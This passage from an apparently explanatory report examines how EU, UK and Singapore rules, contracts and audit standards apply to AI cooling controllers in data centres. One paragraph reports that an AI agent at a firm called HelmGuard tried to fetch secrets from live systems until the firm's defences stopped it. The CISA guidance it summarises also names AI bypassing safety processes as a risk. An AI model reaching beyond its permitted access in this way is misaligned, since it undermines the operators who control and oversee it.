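An incident also counts if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of the operator's annual turnover, whichever is lower. These thresholds cover far more outages than the AI Act's test of a "serious and irreversible" disruption. In October 2025, AWS's database was unreachable for more than two and a half hours. A similar fault in a European region would probably be reportable under NIS2, even if engineers repaired it and no AI was involved.

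Operators do not have to report near misses, which would normally include a plant returning to its old rules without any effect on customers. Incidents too small to report individually must be reported together only if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly exceed the financial threshold. Suppose a large operator loses €300,000 to a cooling fault in March and €250,000 to another in June. If the same faulty sensor gave the controller wrong readings both times, the operator has to report them. An operator that cannot reconstruct either incident might record them as unrelated equipment faults and report neither.

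### Banks and their technology suppliers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had to follow a stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their information systems in a controlled way. Mondaq lists the supporting rules, which include Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 on managing technology risk and 2024/1773 on contracts for services that support critical or important functions. Firms may take their size and risk into account when they write their policies, according to Glama's copy of Regulation 2024/1774.

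Under Regulation 2024/1774, the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request and implement it. A controller that retrains nightly is hard to reconcile with this rule, because one piece of software may propose, test and install the new model. A bank that ran such a controller in its own data centre could have an independent team set the tests, and could keep the pass marks where the retraining software cannot change them.

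Most banks rent computing services, so DORA affects a cooling controller mainly through contracts. For critical functions, the contract must give the bank and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit, and provide a transition period if it ends. These rights apply to the bank's own supplier, such as a cloud provider, but the company that wrote the provider's cooling software may be two contracts further down the supply chain.

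Regulators can also supervise the largest technology suppliers directly. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the UK Treasury designated four global cloud and technology providers as critical third parties in July 2026 and has since added five more. The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system. It is unclear how far their oversight would extend to the cooling plant that supports a designated cloud service.

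### The UK's pending rules

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). However, the UK's main cybersecurity regulations will not cover the sector until Parliament passes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described as upcoming on 1 December 2026. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that even after the Bill passes, the duties will start only through secondary legislation, and the government first has to write codes of practice.

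The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres with an IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for its own needs. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that the definition of a data centre service includes cooling and environmental control systems, so a fault in a cooling controller could fall within scope. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise operators. They would have to notify it of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a report within 72 hours and alert customers who may be affected (Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

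The UK government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, with consultation and further legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment would let the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. He describes an agent at his own firm, HelmGuard, that tried to fetch secrets from live systems until the firm's defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, any report would be voluntary. The same would apply to a learning controller if a local check blocked its bad commands.

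A cooling controller may not count as an AI agent. Written evidence to the UK Parliament proposed collecting incident information on "autonomous and adaptive ML systems", a description that would fit learning controllers better.

Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 that will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that the licensing rules will cover recovery from system misconfiguration as well as fire, flood and power cuts. Including misconfiguration helps with automated changes, because operators must plan for a bad setting whether a person or a program made it.

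### Guidance on AI in industrial plant

The guidance most closely related to learning controllers is not legally binding. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as a building management system. The risks CISA describes include models of a process drifting over time and AI bypassing safety processes.

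The agencies ask operators to keep people in the decision process, to make sure the plant can keep running safely when the AI fails, and to find out from suppliers what AI their products contain. For a cooling plant, running safely after an AI failure means having an independent local check and a tested sequence of operations. Keeping people in the decision process could mean that they decide on the limits, the retraining plan and each return to AI control after a failure, rather than on every command.

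*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from New Zealand's NCSC, describes itself as practical information and sets no penalty for operators who ignore its advice. However, if an operator copies its request for supplier transparency into a purchase agreement, the request becomes contractually binding on the supplier.

### What auditors test

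Customers seldom inspect a data centre in person and usually rely on an auditor's report or certificate. Four sets of standards are especially relevant. NIST SP 800-53, from the US standards institute, is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use and many cloud providers follow. SOC 2 is a type of report in which an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American accounting profession. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a matrix of AI controls, and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) explain how to audit them.

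| Standard | What an auditor looks for | Weakness with a learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-3 | Review, approval and a record of each controlled change | The operator decides which changes to control and may omit retraining |
| NIST SP 800-53, control AU-3 | Log entries with the event, time, place, source, outcome and identities involved | An entry can meet the control without the model version or the reason |
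| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Authorisation, testing and approval of changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | Auditors usually take samples from the company's own list of changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes for assessing AI risks, monitoring systems, logging events and managing suppliers | A certificate covers the management system, not a particular model |
| Cloud Security Alliance, control AIS-03 | Visibility of automated repairs that start when a measurement crosses a threshold | A provider can see an action without knowing whether it was a good one |

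The last of these comes closest to an audit of automation itself. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of unusual resource use by a tenant, which software might respond to automatically. Under another control, auditors check the logs for automated repairs, review failover procedures and request records of disaster recovery tests. But the guidelines mainly concern generative AI services, so an auditor would have to adapt them to a cooling plant. They call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. A controller that retrains nightly will have used 365 models between two annual audits, and the operator has to decide which of them, if any, were significant changes.

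### One control, applied to nightly retraining

CM-3 reads as if a person proposes each change and a committee considers it. A learning controller could still supply evidence for every part of CM-3 if the operator has approved a retraining plan in advance.

| Requirement of CM-3 | Usual evidence for a human change | Possible evidence for nightly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which changes to control | A policy that lists software and settings | The same policy, extended to model weights, limits and training data |
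| Review and approve the change | A signed request | The approved plan and last night's test results |
| Document the decision | An entry in the change system | An automatic record that the model passed or failed, with the plan's version |
| Implement only what was approved | A software version that matches the request | A hash of the running model that matches the hash of the tested one |
| Keep records | Archived requests | Archived weights, data version and test results |
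| Monitor the process | A periodic check of past requests | A count of failed models, and a deliberately bad model that the tests should reject |
| Provide oversight | Minutes of a change committee | Minutes of the committee's six-monthly review of the plan |

The matching hashes matter most because, without them, an auditor can confirm that a model passed the tests but not that the same model then controlled the plant.

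Automated records also make a more thorough audit possible. When people make the changes, an auditor might examine 25 of 365 change requests. If three of the 365 had skipped the tests, the sample would have only a 19% chance of including any of them. A script can compare all 365 model hashes with the test results in seconds. The auditor still has to check that the list of models is complete, for example by comparing it with the storage service's log.

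Some auditors may not accept a standing plan as approval of a model that did not exist when the committee signed the plan. CM-3 can accommodate such a plan because the organisation defines which types of change it controls and how. The case for treating the plan as approval is much weaker if the plan has no pass marks.

### Tenant, operator and supplier

Suppose a company rents space for its servers in a data centre, and the operator has bought a learning controller for the cooling from a supplier. The controller lets the water get too warm, and the servers slow down. The tenant's contract is with the operator, which may have promised to keep the air below a certain temperature. The operator is normally liable for breaking that promise even if the supplier's software was at fault, and must then try to recover the cost from the supplier. The tenant usually has no contract with the supplier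 and no right to demand anything from it.

The sums may differ greatly at each step. For example, if the operator owes its tenants €2 million and the supplier has limited its liability to one year's fee of €200,000, the operator bears the other €1.8 million. These figures are invented, but suppliers commonly limit their liability this way.

The evidence is also divided among the three companies.

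| Company | Evidence it probably holds | Evidence it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Server temperatures and slowed computing jobs | Setpoints, limits and alarms |
| Operator | Building logs, maintenance records and overrides | Model weights and training data in the supplier's cloud |
| Supplier | Models, test results and predictions | Sensor recalibrations and the tenants' losses |

In the earlier example of a sensor that read 2°F too low, the supplier would see a controller that appeared to keep the water within its limit, while the tenant would see hot servers. Only the operator's maintenance records could explain the difference, so an investigation by any one company could reach the wrong conclusion.

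techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that accountability is moving from customers to the suppliers whose software runs parts of their business. Commercially this may be true, but suppliers also have an interest in how the risk is shared. NIS2 still places its duties on the data centre operator, who has to manage the risks from suppliers and report significant incidents whoever caused them. The UK Bill could change this for some suppliers, because it would let regulators designate critical ones and subject them to mandatory cybersecurity requirements, as a factsheet from the UK government explains.

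### What the contract has to settle

The European Commission requires operators under NIS2 to include certain terms in supplier contracts where appropriate. The supplier must report incidents that threaten the operator's systems "without undue delay", handle vulnerabilities, accept rules on subcontractors, and return and dispose of information when the contract ends. The operator must also have a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports, so a supplier can comply by providing a report without ever letting the operator see a model. The required terms do not include model versions or a right to stop the system, so the operator has to negotiate these separately.

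The illustrative terms below cover the main gaps.

| Matter | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Logs and models | The operator receives every decision record daily, and a copy of each model with the software needed to replay it |
| Updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model structure, objective or set of inputs; nightly retraining follows an agreed plan |
| Right to stop | The operator may return to the old rules at any time without penalty, and only the operator may restart the controller |
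| Incidents | The supplier gives notice within four hours, preserves all records and makes an engineer available |
| End of contract | The operator keeps the records and a working replay system for three years |

A supplier might refuse to hand over its models because they are trade secrets. This objection is stronger for the software, which the supplier sells to many customers, than for weights that describe one particular plant. The supplier and customer could deposit the software and weights with an independent party, which would release them after a serious incident or if the supplier went out of business.

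Even when the operator has the right to switch off the AI controller, the payment terms can discourage its use. If the operator has guaranteed 8,000 hours of AI control a year, 760 hours remain for faults, maintenance and practice with the old rules. One eight-hour drill a month would use 96 of them. After a summer with many faults, staff might hesitate to switch the controller off even though they are allowed to. Contracts that guarantee hours and contracts based on a share of the savings both need an exception for safety stops.

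The parties to a contract may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for AI agents, points out that an agent can do harm without any attacker. The parties may then dispute whether the harm is a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limitation of the technology. The same question arises when a learning controller makes a wrong prediction and the water exceeds its limit. The supplier can call this a limitation because each component worked as designed, but the operator will probably call it a defect.

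The contract could avoid this argument by using measurements to define an incident as any command outside the limits, any reading more than 1°F beyond a limit, or any automatic return to the old rules. The supplier would have to give notice and preserve the records in each case, and the parties could argue about fault later. This definition would also cover near misses, which NIS2 does not require the operator to report.

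At the end of the contract, the duty to dispose of information can conflict with the need to keep evidence. If the supplier deletes its training data when it leaves, nobody can investigate a fault discovered a month later. The operator should therefore receive and test a complete copy before any deletion. EU Recommendation 2026/2394 contains voluntary standard clauses for cloud contracts, and the Society for Computers & Law says these clauses should help smaller businesses in particular. They cover areas such as switching providers and business continuity, so an operator would still have to add terms on models and replay.

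### What a customer can learn from an audit report

A SOC 2 report contains the auditor's opinion and a description of the system. The more thorough Type 2 version also describes the tests of each control over a period of months and any failures found, while a Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read either. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much shorter and may show little more than the company's name, the scope of the certification and the dates.

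Even a clean Type 2 report may contain nothing about the cooling controller. The company defines the system that the auditor examines and may include only its servers and software. It may also exclude a supplier's controls (the carve-out method), and the customer then needs a separate report from the supplier. Even if the auditor tested 25 changes and found no problem, the customer does not know whether the list of changes included retraining.

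A tenant who reads such a report should therefore ask whether it covers cooling control, whether it excludes the controller's supplier, and whether the operator treats a new model as a change. The report will probably not contain the model versions, the temperature margin or the number of times the plant fell back to its old rules. A bank with audit rights under DORA may be able to inspect some of these records. A small company in the same building has to accept what the operator offers, but it can at least record the temperature at its own servers and ask for a contract term that requires the operator to report each fallback.
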